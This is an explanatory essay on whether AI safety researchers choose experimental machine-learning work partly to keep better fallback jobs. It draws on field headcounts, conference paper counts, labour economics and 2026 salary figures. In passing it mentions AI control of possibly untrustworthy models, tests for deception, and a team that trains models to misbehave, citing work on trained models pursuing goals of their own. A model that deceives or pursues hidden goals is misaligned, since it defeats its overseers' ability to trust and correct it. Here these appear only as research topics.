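# Transferable machine-learning skills as a career hedge in AI safety research

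## The claim and the background it needs

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. A mathematics graduate who wants to join the field might spend two years on interpretability experiments, working out which computations inside a trained language model produce its answers. Or she might spend them on agent foundations, proving theorems about what goal-directed agents are and how they must behave. If the funding then stops or the work goes badly, and she needs another job, the experiments would give her two years of machine-learning (ML) engineering to put on her CV, while two years of unusual mathematics may mean little to an employer outside the field.

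The career-hedge claim is that this difference in fallback jobs has helped move AI safety research toward experiments, beyond the effect of researchers' beliefs about which work matters. Commenters on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 forum post, made a version of this claim about interpretability. Knowing what these researchers do day to day and who pays them helps in judging the claim.

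### What the researchers do

Empirical safety research is safety work done by running experiments on existing ML models. MATS, a fellowship programme that trains new safety researchers, defines its empirical track as work whose main tool is ML engineering, whatever the topic. Topics include interpretability, evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points). It is the programme's largest track and the most common way into technical safety work.

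*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Fellows at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released a tool that draws attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps a model took to reach an output. In a day with the tool, a researcher might give the model a prompt, draw the graph and pick out a feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that seems to stand for some concept. She guesses what the feature does, changes its value and runs the model again. If the output changes as she predicted, she keeps the guess and moves on to the next one. This work usually leads to a paper, often with code. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published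 work from it.

Whether such work makes AI safer is still an open question. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. A graduate who is also unsure has some freedom to decide on other grounds.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and rational decisions are. Its practitioners hope it will provide a foundation for alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Dovetail, a small research group, offered a ten-week fellowship in the subject in 2026. Its fellows look for formal definitions of useful concepts, prove theorems about them, read papers together and meet two to five times a week. Newcomers take about six weeks to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. None of the work involves machine learning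 as such, though the group expects its theorems to apply to ML systems.

A typical result comes from Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They consider an agent in a world with n states and m actions in each. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ policies. They ask how much an observer who initially knows nothing about how actions move the world from one state to another would learn about the world from being told which policy earns the most reward in it.

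The proof takes any two policies and, in each state where they differ, swaps the effects of the two actions. The second policy then does in the altered world what the first did in the original. The swap is reversible and preserves volume in the space of possible worlds, so each policy is best in an equal share of that space. Ties are negligibly rare as long as some states carry more reward than others. With n states and m actions, learning which policy is best therefore shrinks the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information. For ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. The authors hope such results will help people judge, from performance alone, when to trust a system.

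MATS expects theoretical results to take longer than empirical ones, and it expects many fellows on its theory track to keep refining their results after the programme ends.

Governance theory is conceptual research on how societies should govern powerful AI. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) distinguishes governance research from lab governance, which means getting AI companies to adopt particular measures, and from policy jobs in government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, makes a similar distinction in its *Open Positions*, with a separate fellowship track for projects other than research.

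GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* includes a workstream on third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside body checks whether an AI company follows its own safety rules. A researcher on that project might draft a passage on what evidence the reviewer should see, then defend it before colleagues. A year as a GovAI *Research Scholar* typically produces papers, policy memos and reports. *AI policy and strategy research*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that even when a government enacts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a given piece of research made any difference.

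These kinds of work overlap. GovAI counts some technical research as governance, including work on how to evaluate AI systems, and some mentors on the MATS theory track pair theorems with experiments. Any count of how many people do each kind of work depends on how the counter classifies such cases.

### Who pays them

AI companies, universities and nonprofits employ most technical safety researchers, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. Large employers of empirical researchers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute also hire them. There are fewer theoretical jobs, especially for people who carry out research that someone else leads. Most of those are in universities, according to 80,000 Hours, with some at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and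 a few inside AI companies. Governance researchers work at think tanks such as RAND, at nonprofits such as GovAI, in government bodies and in the policy teams of AI companies.

Grants pay for much of the rest, and they can be small. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, paid for Dovetail's fellowship, and any extension beyond ten weeks depended on more funding. The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory in the Czech Republic, applied for a grant to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared another seminar. Short terms are normal for beginners in every branch, though, so the graduate will soon have to think about what comes next whichever one she chooses. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and GovAI's scholars have a fixed twelve-month contract.

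### Outside options and hedges

An outside option is the best job a person could get if she left or lost her current line of work. Economists use the term a little more broadly. In *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025), it means anything a person can fall back on after seeing how a gamble turned out. If her chosen path turns out to be worth v to her and the fallback is worth k, she gets the larger of the two. Curello and colleagues prove that gaining an outside option always makes a person's choices less risk-averse.

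That result seems to count against the career-hedge claim, but the two concern different kinds of fallback. In the model of Curello and colleagues, the fallback is the same whichever gamble a person picks. For example, a graduate with five years of software engineering can return to it after agent foundations just as well as after interpretability. Having that fallback should make her readier to take the riskier path, which looks like the subject where success is rare and slow. In the career-hedge claim, the fallback depends on the choice, because two years of experiments raise k more than two years of theorems do. Only that difference can give her a reason to prefer interpretability.

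A career hedge is a choice that a person makes partly because it keeps a good outside option open in case her preferred career fails. She can choose interpretability partly for this reason and also think it is important.

An outside option can also be a different job at the same company. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic tells applicants that training its interpretability tools looks a lot like pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. An engineer who moved from interpretability to pretraining would stay at Anthropic but leave safety research for capabilities work, the research and engineering that make AI systems more able or more useful.

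Three other motives can lead the graduate to choose interpretability, and people easily mistake them for hedging. She is not hedging if she would choose it just as readily with every job outside AI safety closed to her and the pay, positions and daily work inside the field unchanged.

Higher pay now would still be a motive after that change. The Anthropic advertisement offers $315,000 to $560,000 a year for the safety job itself. For beginners, the pay gap varies by programme. Dovetail paid £30 an hour, or £1,200 for a forty-hour week, while the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing gives £2,310 a week for Anthropic's fellows in Britain. Someone with both offers could choose the experimental work for the money alone. MATS offers its Winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month whatever their track, and only the computing budget differs. Stipends cannot explain which track MATS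 applicants prefer, so they are a better group in which to look for hedging.

The wish for a more secure safety job would also remain. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full-time on safety, and a graduate may choose experiments because she wants to do the same. She is then trying to stay in the field, whereas hedging means preparing to leave it. According to MATS, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Outside options matter most to the other quarter, and to current fellows who fear they will join it. In practice the two motives are hard to separate, because the same ML skills serve both.

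The last motive that can be mistaken for career hedging is the wish for quick, measurable results. The organisers of AFFINE argue that status and funding favour work whose progress others can easily see. They add that most training programmes want results within months, so newcomers drift toward tractable sub-problems and away from the foundations. Ngo recommends fast feedback because it shows beginners what they are good at. Neither consideration involves jobs elsewhere, and a graduate who never needed to earn a living might still prefer experiments that quickly show whether she was wrong. The motives do overlap, since a paper finished in four months also looks good on a job application.

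### The four premises

As an explanation of the whole field, the career-hedge claim needs four things to be true:

1. The field has moved toward empirical work. This rise in the share of AI safety research that is experimental machine learning is the empirical shift.
2. Empirical work gives better outside options than agent foundations or governance theory.
3. Researchers respond to that difference when they choose what to work on.
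4. Their response is large beside the other causes of the shift, above all their beliefs about which work is important.

The first premise concerns shares, so it can hold even if the number of theorists has grown. The second is more doubtful for governance theory than for agent foundations, because GovAI's former staff and scholars have gone on to jobs in government, think tanks and AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison also has to be between two paths for the same person. Someone who can prove theorems about optimal policies might well get an ML job because of her mathematics, so the comparison should measure how much better her prospects would be after two years of experiments.

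The third premise requires that the fallback change people's choices, though nobody has to calculate. A selection effect can look much the same. If theorists leave the field when their grants end while experimenters find new posts in it, the mix of researchers changes even though nobody has chosen differently because of the fallback.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, because the claim can be true of some people and still explain little of the overall pattern. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80 of 100 newcomers choose empirical work. Forty of them count fallback jobs among their reasons, but 30 of those 40 would have chosen it anyway. The hedge therefore changed ten people's choices, and without it the empirical share would be 70%. Now suppose the share was 50% ten years earlier. The hedge explains at most ten points of the thirty-point rise, and only if it changed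 nobody's choice back then. If it already led ten in every hundred newcomers to choose empirical work, it raised the share equally in both years and explains none of the rise.

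## How far AI safety research has moved toward experiments

The size of AI safety research's shift toward experiments since 2015 is much less certain than its direction. Three recent counts, of staff, conference papers and research agendas, give a fairly detailed picture of the field today, but there are only rough estimates for 2015.

### Staff at safety organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, estimates that the field has about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. Three years earlier, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he had put the figures at 300 and 100. For the 2025 estimate, he used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, then guessed the number of full-time-equivalent staff working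 on AI safety at each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

McAleese also fitted growth curves for 2010 to 2025, which put annual growth at 21% for technical staff, 24% for technical organisations and about 30% for non-technical staff. Most of the technical growth came after 2020. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research agendas, also puts the technical field's growth at around 20% a year.

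McAleese gives each organisation a single category. His entries for the 67 technical organisations active in 2025 add up as follows:

| Category | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 | 5% |
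| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control (getting safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy) | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Nine other categories | 41 | 7% |

Of the eight people in agent foundations, five work at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. They make up 1.3% of the 604 technical staff. Until 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which McAleese lists with ten technical staff, was a larger employer. MIRI then turned from technical research to communications and policy, and it now appears in his non-technical table with five people in advocacy.

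"Agent foundations" is a narrow label, though. McAleese lists the Alignment Research Center's four people separately, under theoretical research. Adding them and everyone in the other categories that might contain theory (provably safe AI, multi-agent alignment, value learning, brain-like AI and interdisciplinary work) raises the total to 38 people, or about 6%. That still leaves out some mathematical work, such as that of Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks but is counted under interpretability.

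McAleese's headcount is probably too low. He counts 40 safety staff at Anthropic and puts them all under interpretability, but Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams there, only one of which is interpretability. He counts 30 at Google DeepMind, where a commenter thought the safety team had more than 40 people, and McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating both companies. Adding more company staff would push agent foundations' share below 1.3%.

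Counting more academics could instead raise the share of theorists. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an academic working on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics do safety research without using the label, and the commenter suspected that Chinese institutes were missing too. Since most theory posts are in universities, some of the missing people are presumably theorists. The count for agent foundations is only eight, so a few omissions could change its share considerably. If McAleese had overlooked two dozen academics in agent foundations and nobody else, including them would raise its share to 5%, still a small part of the field.

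### Papers at machine-learning conferences

In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. The model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains.

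The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety papers. There were nine in 2019, 48 in 2022, 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Safety overlaps with neighbouring subjects, and different instructions to the model would have changed how it classified some papers, but hardly enough to eliminate a 25-fold rise in share.

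Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, or 28% of the safety total. Alignment training comes next with 457. Agent foundations (27 papers) and policy and governance (26) each make up just over 1%.

That is close to the 1.3% in McAleese's headcount, but the agreement means little because machine-learning conferences miss much of the work in theory and governance. They do not publish policy memos, and much agent foundations research comes out as forum posts. They also miss some experimental work. AI control has only nine papers, a third as many as agent foundations, although McAleese counts slightly more people working on AI control. Much safety research of every kind appears in preprints, reports and blog posts and never goes through a conference.

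The conference figures are better evidence of change within experimental work. They cannot show a decline in theory, because these conferences never published much of it. From 2020 to 2022 the largest subdomain was adversarial robustness, making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and tests for dangerous capabilities and for deception grew from almost nothing. Over 90% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly describe the last three years.

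The same researchers also checked the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026, or 16%. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of these links, but even allowing for that, most of the growth has come from outside the dedicated safety community.

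The more the growth in experimental safety research comes from established ML researchers entering the field, the less of it the career hedge can explain. A professor who has trained neural networks for ten years and now publishes a paper on interpretability already has the ML skills that employers want, and she probably never considered working on agent foundations. Her arrival makes the field more experimental, but it has nothing to do with a graduate's choice between two kinds of training.

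### Staff per research agenda

Reviewers at Arb Research sorted about 800 links, mainly papers and blog posts from December 2024 to November 2025, into research agendas. For most agendas, they also estimated a range for the number of full-time staff, using public information and spending about two hours on each entry.

The review's ranges for the fourteen interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934 people, compared with between 14 and 73 for the eight theory agendas that have an estimate. The review gives no estimate for agent foundations itself, but the entry names eight researchers. *Theory*, the review's web page on this work, lists ten papers for agent foundations. Sparse coding, one interpretability method, has 44 papers.

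Adding up the ranges to get these totals counts some people more than once because, as Arb Research explains in *Methodology*, a person can appear under several agendas. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability, for example, name the same ten researchers and have the same estimate of 30 to 60 staff. The totals are therefore not headcounts, and the upper figure for interpretability is larger than McAleese's figure for the whole technical field.

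The comparison can still give a rough lower limit. Even with the lowest total for interpretability and the highest for theory, interpretability is about five times as large. Theory could fairly include two agendas that Arb Research files elsewhere, on AI with mathematical safety guarantees and on the game theory of several AIs. Counting them at the top of their ranges brings theory to 183 people and makes interpretability only twice as large. But interpretability is just one kind of experimental research. Capability evaluations and red-teaming have over 100 staff each, and Arb Research puts the teams that adjust models' behaviour after initial training at more than 500 people "in some sense".

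Arb Research also admits that its review mostly covers work on problems that people can already write papers about. This biases the review toward experiments, because a theorist who spends two years looking for the right definition may produce nothing for it to list.

The absolute number of theorists may therefore be much higher than McAleese's table suggests. AI Safety Tracker, an events listing, announced a five-day conference on theoretical alignment in Berkeley in August 2026 as a gathering of more than 100 researchers. The programme ranged from agent foundations to the supervision of models stronger than their supervisors. People can attend such a conference without working on theory full-time, but the community interested in the mathematics of alignment is clearly larger than eight people.

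### What the field looked like around 2015

To tell whether the field has shifted toward experiments, we need to compare these shares with an earlier one. McAleese's graphs go back to 2010, but we can't use them for this because he gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. For example, his graph shows Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, with 30 safety staff from that year on.

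McAleese's entries for 2015 add up to 56 technical staff, including 30 at DeepMind and ten at MIRI, which would make agent foundations 18% of the field. But a commenter who was around at the time recalled at most 30 people working on extreme risks from AI, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. If there were 30 people and ten were at MIRI, the share was a third. MIRI's ten is also a later figure, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that the error works against the first premise, because McAleese's method counts company researchers who had not yet arrived in 2015 and so makes theory look smaller that year than it probably was.

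His 2022 estimate assumed, more realistically, that each organisation grows steadily from zero to its present size. It gave fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the newer method gives more than 100. Other people's estimates fit the lower figure better. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the field at about 30 people in 2017, and the news site Vox put it at about 50 in 2020. None of these estimates separated theoretical work from experiments.

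One attempt to track the field's make-up over time collects 323 documented events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as the founding of an organisation or the publication of an important paper. Its compiler classifies 67% of the events up to 2013 as foundations and strategy, a group that includes agent foundations, forecasting and philosophical work on humanity's long-term risks. For 2024 to 2026 the figure is 6%, while technical safety accounts for about 60%. However, the early share is based on only nine events, and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly. Because the group also includes philosophy about long-term risk, its share does not measure agent foundations alone. The collection supports the direction of the shift but cannot be used to measure its size.

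Theory's share of technical staff fell mostly because other areas grew, based on a rough comparison of McAleese's entries. They list ten people in agent foundations in 2015, 18 just before MIRI changed course and eight in 2025. MIRI's departure more than halved the subject's listed staff, but if MIRI had kept its ten researchers, agent foundations would still have had only 18 of 614 technical staff, or 2.9%. That is far below its share in 2015, whether that was 18% or a third.

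So an explanation based on the career hedge mainly has to account for why the hundreds of people who joined after 2015 went into experimental work. Theorists giving up theory matters less, because there were never many of them.

### Governance grew as well

The share of all AI safety staff who do experimental work probably fell between 2022 and 2025, because non-technical work such as governance grew faster than technical work. Between McAleese's two estimates, technical staff doubled while non-technical staff grew fivefold, so the technical share of the field fell from 75% to about 55%. The experimental share could have risen only if theorists had made up more than a quarter of technical staff in 2022, and nothing in McAleese's entries suggests that they did.

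The estimate of fivefold growth is probably too high. McAleese's list of non-technical organisations became longer, and both of his estimates include people whose work has little to do with extreme risks. In 2022 a commenter thought about 55 non-technical researchers was more accurate than McAleese's original 93. In 2025 a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese listed there worked on the governance of very powerful AI.

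Much non-technical AI safety work is not research. McAleese's non-technical table lists 489 people: 223 in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy and 26 in forecasting and other jobs. The governance group includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 35 at the British and American government institutes. An AI Office employee who checks whether a company has met its legal duties is doing policy work, so her job is not evidence about governance theory.

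The research category and GovAI, whose 40 people McAleese puts under governance, are better places to look for people working on governance theory. Their combined total of about 200 is a generous upper limit, because it includes 15 people at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and many who research particular policies. The entries don't show how many of the 200 do conceptual work, and there is no comparable breakdown for 2022.

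Google Scholar profiles also suggest that governance research has grown. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who had tagged their profile "AI governance", and in 2025 he found more than 300. Anyone can add the tag, including a lawyer who works on privacy. But a sixfold rise in three years, while technical staff only doubled, makes it hard to argue that governance research as a whole has shrunk relative to experimental work. This weakens the case for a hedge that would have steered people away from governance. Governance theory may have shrunk relative to applied policy work, but that would be a move toward policy rather than toward machine learning.

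## Which research skills other employers pay for

The second premise of the career-hedge claim is that doing experiments improves a newcomer's job prospects elsewhere more than doing theory does. This depends on which skills each kind of work teaches and which other employers will pay for them.

### General and specific skills

Labour economists usually start from Gary Becker's distinction between general and specific training in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962). General training makes a worker more productive at many firms. A machinist who learns the trade in the army, for example, can use it at a steel or aircraft company. Specific training raises a worker's productivity more at the firm that provides it than anywhere else. Learning how one company organises its work is mostly specific training. Completely specific training would not raise what the worker could earn elsewhere.

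Becker used the distinction to work out who pays for training. When firms compete for workers, general training raises a worker's wage by as much as it raises her output, so a firm that paid for it would get nothing back. Trainees pay instead, by accepting a lower wage while they learn. If a trainee could produce $60,000 worth of work in a year and her training costs $15,000, she earns $45,000 that year. With specific training, the firm and the worker tend to share the cost, because each loses something if she leaves.

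The American armed forces paid much of the cost of training pilots and then offered them lower pay than civilian employers did. Becker reports that well over 90% of commercial airline pilots in the United States had received much of their training in the forces, and that re-enlistment was lower where the forces taught more skills useful in civilian jobs.

MATS, a safety fellowship, pays the same stipend on every track, so a fellow who learns machine learning there does not take the pay cut that Becker's model would predict. A donor pays for her training in this general skill, which she keeps when she leaves.

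But few useful skills are specific to a single firm. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, proposed treating every skill as general, with each employer weighting the skills differently. He described a Silicon Valley start-up that sold tax software and wanted managers who knew tax law, economics and Java. Many firms want each of those skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions. A manager who left would probably have to take a job that used only some of what she knew.

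In Lazear's model, a worker has two skills, in amounts A and B. An employer that gives weight λ to the first skill pays her λA + (1 − λ)B. If she moves from an employer with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂, her pay falls by (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B). She loses most when she has much more of one skill than the other and the new employer weights them very differently from the old one.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two years of experiments leave a graduate with 8 units of machine-learning skill and 3 of mathematics, and that two years of theory leave her with the reverse. An AI company gives machine learning a weight of 0.9 and a trading firm gives it 0.3. Her value to each would be:

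| Two years spent on | AI company | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Theory | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Her outside option is the better of the two jobs, so it is worth 7.5 after experiments and 6.5 after theory. Without the trading firm, it would still be worth 7.5 after experiments but only 3.5 after theory. The second premise therefore depends heavily on whether some employer outside the field pays well for mathematics.

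A skill's value elsewhere also depends on how many employers want it. Lazear shows that a worker with two offers loses less by moving than a worker with only one, because she can pick the closer match. Many companies want people who can train neural networks but few want people who can prove theorems about agents, so a theorist is more likely to end up in a job that uses only part of her skill.

Evidence from ordinary workers gives this view some support. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson studied Americans who lost their jobs between 1984 and 2000, using measures of four basic skills to compare their old and new jobs. Wage losses were more closely associated with a change in the mix of skills than with a change of industry or occupation. If the same is true of researchers, an interpretability researcher who leaves safety for an ordinary ML team may lose little pay, since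 she would be doing much the same work.

### What each kind of safety work teaches

Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* divides technical AI research into four skills. Software engineering means building the infrastructure and environments that experiments need. ML implementation means turning a research idea into a working model. Research direction means having good ideas and designing experiments to test them. Theory means mathematical reasoning and building useful abstractions.

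By Gleave's account, research engineers have a lot of ML implementation and some software engineering. Deep-learning researchers need both implementation and research direction. He describes agent foundations as primarily theory. Governance theory falls outside his scheme, because its main skills are policy analysis and writing. The three kinds of safety work therefore build roughly these mixes:

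| Skill | Empirical research | Agent foundations | Governance theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Some | Little | Little |
| ML implementation | A lot | Little | Little |
| Choosing experiments | Some, more for people who lead projects | Little | Little |
| Mathematical theory | Little, with exceptions | A lot | Little |

The empirical column covers varied kinds of work. In 2026 MATS analysed how its research groups had ranked applicants. Interpretability groups put the most weight on mathematics and research skills. Control and oversight groups cared more about software engineering and soft skills, while capability evaluation groups weighted the technical skills about equally. An interpretability researcher's skills may therefore be closer to a theorist's than to those of a colleague who builds monitoring systems.

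Some of these skills are also easier to learn later than others. Gleave thinks a strong software engineer can typically learn ML implementation, given time to get used to it, and that numerical programming and an aptitude for applied mathematics help. Research direction and theory take much longer to learn and usually require working with experienced researchers. This weakens the second premise for theorists who can already program, since they could learn much of what they lack after losing a grant, though they would be looking for work at the same time.

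### What employers advertised in 2026

Pay roughly indicates how much employers value these mixes of skills. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* is a capabilities job, while its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) is a safety job. For comparison, *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo* at Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, involves training open models but is not specifically a safety job.

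Anthropic runs two shorter programmes that are open to people without a background in machine learning. One is a residency for professors, company founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety (Anthropic, 2026). The other, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is for researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law.

| Position | Employer and date | Advertised pay |
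|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | Anthropic, about May 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 a year |
| Alignment researcher | Anthropic, March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 a year |
| Senior engineer on open models | Ai2, October 2026 | $174,240–$261,360 a year, before bonuses |
| Resident, for six weeks to six months | Anthropic, November 2026 | $350,000–$500,000, annualised |
| Conceptual reasoning fellow, for four months | Anthropic, October 2026 | $300,000–$500,000, annualised |
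| Safety fellow on any track | MATS, for Winter 2027 | $6,400 a month |
| Agent foundations fellow, for ten weeks | Dovetail, 2026 | £30 an hour |

The pretraining and alignment jobs start at the same salary, but the top of the pretraining range is 70% higher. A safety researcher who moved to pretraining might not earn more at first, though she could eventually earn much more. Ai2 pays about half as much as Anthropic's alignment team at both ends of the salary range. Someone running experiments at a nonprofit could therefore earn much more at a company, even if she stayed in safety.

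Beginners earn much less. The MATS stipend would come to $76,800 over a full year, and Dovetail's hourly rate to about £62,000 at forty hours a week. These are training stipends for people starting their careers, so the gap between them and Anthropic's salaries doesn't measure the value of two years of experiments. A fellow who leaves after a few months may be far from qualified for a $350,000 job.

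For the alignment job, Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and some experience of empirical AI research. It holds every interview in Python. A graduate could gain the research experience and at least some of the engineering experience from two years of interpretability work, but would normally gain neither from two years of agent foundations.

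AI companies also pay large salaries for jobs that don't involve training models. In October 2026, Anthropic advertised for a writer with at least eight years of experience to help its executives with major announcements, at a salary of $295,000 to $345,000, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Lists Executive Communications Writer Role With Salary Up to $345,000* (2026). High salaries at these companies partly reflect how much the companies can afford to pay anyone.

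Pay in 2026 also cannot explain choices people made years earlier. The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, which thought AI jobs often paid better. Software engineering was already a well-paid alternative before most of today's safety researchers joined the field.

### Theorists who moved to AI companies

Several well-known theorists have taken jobs at AI companies, which seems to count against the second premise. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI, once the largest employer in agent foundations, and was the first author of a theoretical paper on how a trained model could come to pursue goals of its own. Anthropic now lists him as the leader of its alignment stress-testing team, which builds model organisms, models that the team trains to misbehave in order to study how alignment fails.

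Jan Leike wrote a doctoral thesis on the mathematics of idealised learning agents. He then worked at DeepMind on training systems from human feedback, and later led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Alex Turner proved theorems about when optimal policies seek power. He later ran experiments on steering language models and joined Google DeepMind.

These careers show that early theoretical work doesn't necessarily shut people out of AI companies, but they are weaker evidence about whether theory is a good fallback. All three men moved into experimental safety research, so their careers don't show what an employer with no interest in safety would have paid for their theoretical work. Leike and Turner had also done experiments before they took their later jobs, so it's hard to tell which work got them hired. All three are also well known partly because their careers went well, and a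 theorist who lost her grant and found nothing comparable would be much harder to notice.

Anthropic's residency challenges the premise more strongly, because it takes people before they have learned machine learning. The company notes that many of today's senior AI researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. It says the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most. A mathematics professor could go straight into AI research at an annual rate of at least $350,000.

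But the programme is for people who have already led ambitious technical work. A graduate with two years of experience in agent foundations would rarely qualify, and the hedge is supposed to explain choices like hers. The premise may be false for an established mathematician.

Finance is the other obvious fallback for a mathematician. Trading firms have long recruited people for general mathematical ability, so a graduate who could get such a job after working on agent foundations could probably have got it before. Two more years of proofs might keep her in practice, but a trading firm has little use for definitions of agency. If her degree gets her hired, she can fall back on finance equally well whichever subject she chooses.

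### Governance researchers who change jobs

Governance researchers can apply for Anthropic's fellowship for experts in law, policy and philosophy, which pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. Fellows test how well Claude models reason in their field and build environments for training the models. A philosopher, for instance, might write hard cases that call for moral judgement.

The fellowship is a well-paid outside option, though some of the work could fairly count as capabilities work. Applicants need a doctorate or equivalent research experience and must already use Claude and its coding tool in their daily work. The fellowship ends after four months. It shows that a large AI company will pay for expert judgement about questions that have no checkable answer, but a single temporary programme is a much smaller market than the one for ML engineers.

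Other employers want practical knowledge of government, which governance theory doesn't teach. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Those who hired for governance roles said the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress works. The interviewees thought people could learn much of this only on the job, through mentors and internships.

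A year in a government agency might therefore improve a researcher's prospects more than a year spent on the theory of how to govern advanced AI. Only a few of the 23 interviews were about governance, so this is based on a handful of people's impressions. Still, those impressions suggest the premise is more plausible for governance theory than for governance work as a whole. If governance researchers are hedging, the obvious way to do it is to move into practical policy rather than machine learning.

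Writing and explaining are transferable skills. The interviewees said governance work consists largely of explaining technical matters to non-experts, and they valued candidates who could work with opponents and accept partial wins. A governance theorist who drafts policy memos practices some of these skills.

### Experimenters whom companies might not want

Experience running experiments does not always lead to the jobs that the hedge depends on either. According to the MATS interviews, safety research at the leading AI companies is a separate job from putting safety measures into products. Researchers try out new ideas, and the people who implement them have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. That takes senior software engineering skills, which people typically learn over years in industry, and companies rely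 heavily on their existing engineers to fill these jobs.

A fellow who has spent several months running interpretability experiments has learned little of what product-team jobs require. She may never have worked in a large codebase while hundreds of other people were changing it. The interviewees saw this inexperience as a common weakness and suggested giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases. Her problem fits Lazear's model, because product and safety teams both want engineering skill, but product teams put more weight on a part of it that she has hardly practised.

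Her reputation may also be worth less outside the field. According to the interviews, the strongest hiring signal in AI safety is having worked with someone directly or hearing about them from a trusted colleague, and ordinary academic references count for little. An engineering manager at an unrelated company may never have heard of the safety researcher who recommends her, so her reputation, like her knowledge of the field's problems, is specific to AI safety.

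Even if experiments and theory taught equally valuable skills, experimenters would find theirs easier to prove to other employers, because they can show code. A manager who knows nothing about alignment can read the code, run it and see whether it works, but would have trouble judging a new theorem about agents.

These limits make experimental work less valuable as a fallback, but it would still leave the graduate better placed for a junior ML job than two years of proofs would. However, it would be a mistake to assume that her fallback job would pay the top of Anthropic's pretraining salary range.

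### Whether the work taught the skill

A safety researcher who can get an engineering job may have been able to get it before she joined the field.

Some evidence suggests that engineers bring much of their skill with them. MATS has used CodeSignal, a standard programming test, to choose its fellows, so it was selecting people who could already program. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But MATS found almost no correlation between these scores and mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

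Programming may still be useful in safety research despite the lack of correlation. Mentors rated only the fellows who got in, and most of them probably had good scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. It could also be that a fellow needs a certain amount of skill and gains little from having more. Either way, these fellows had learned to program before they arrived.

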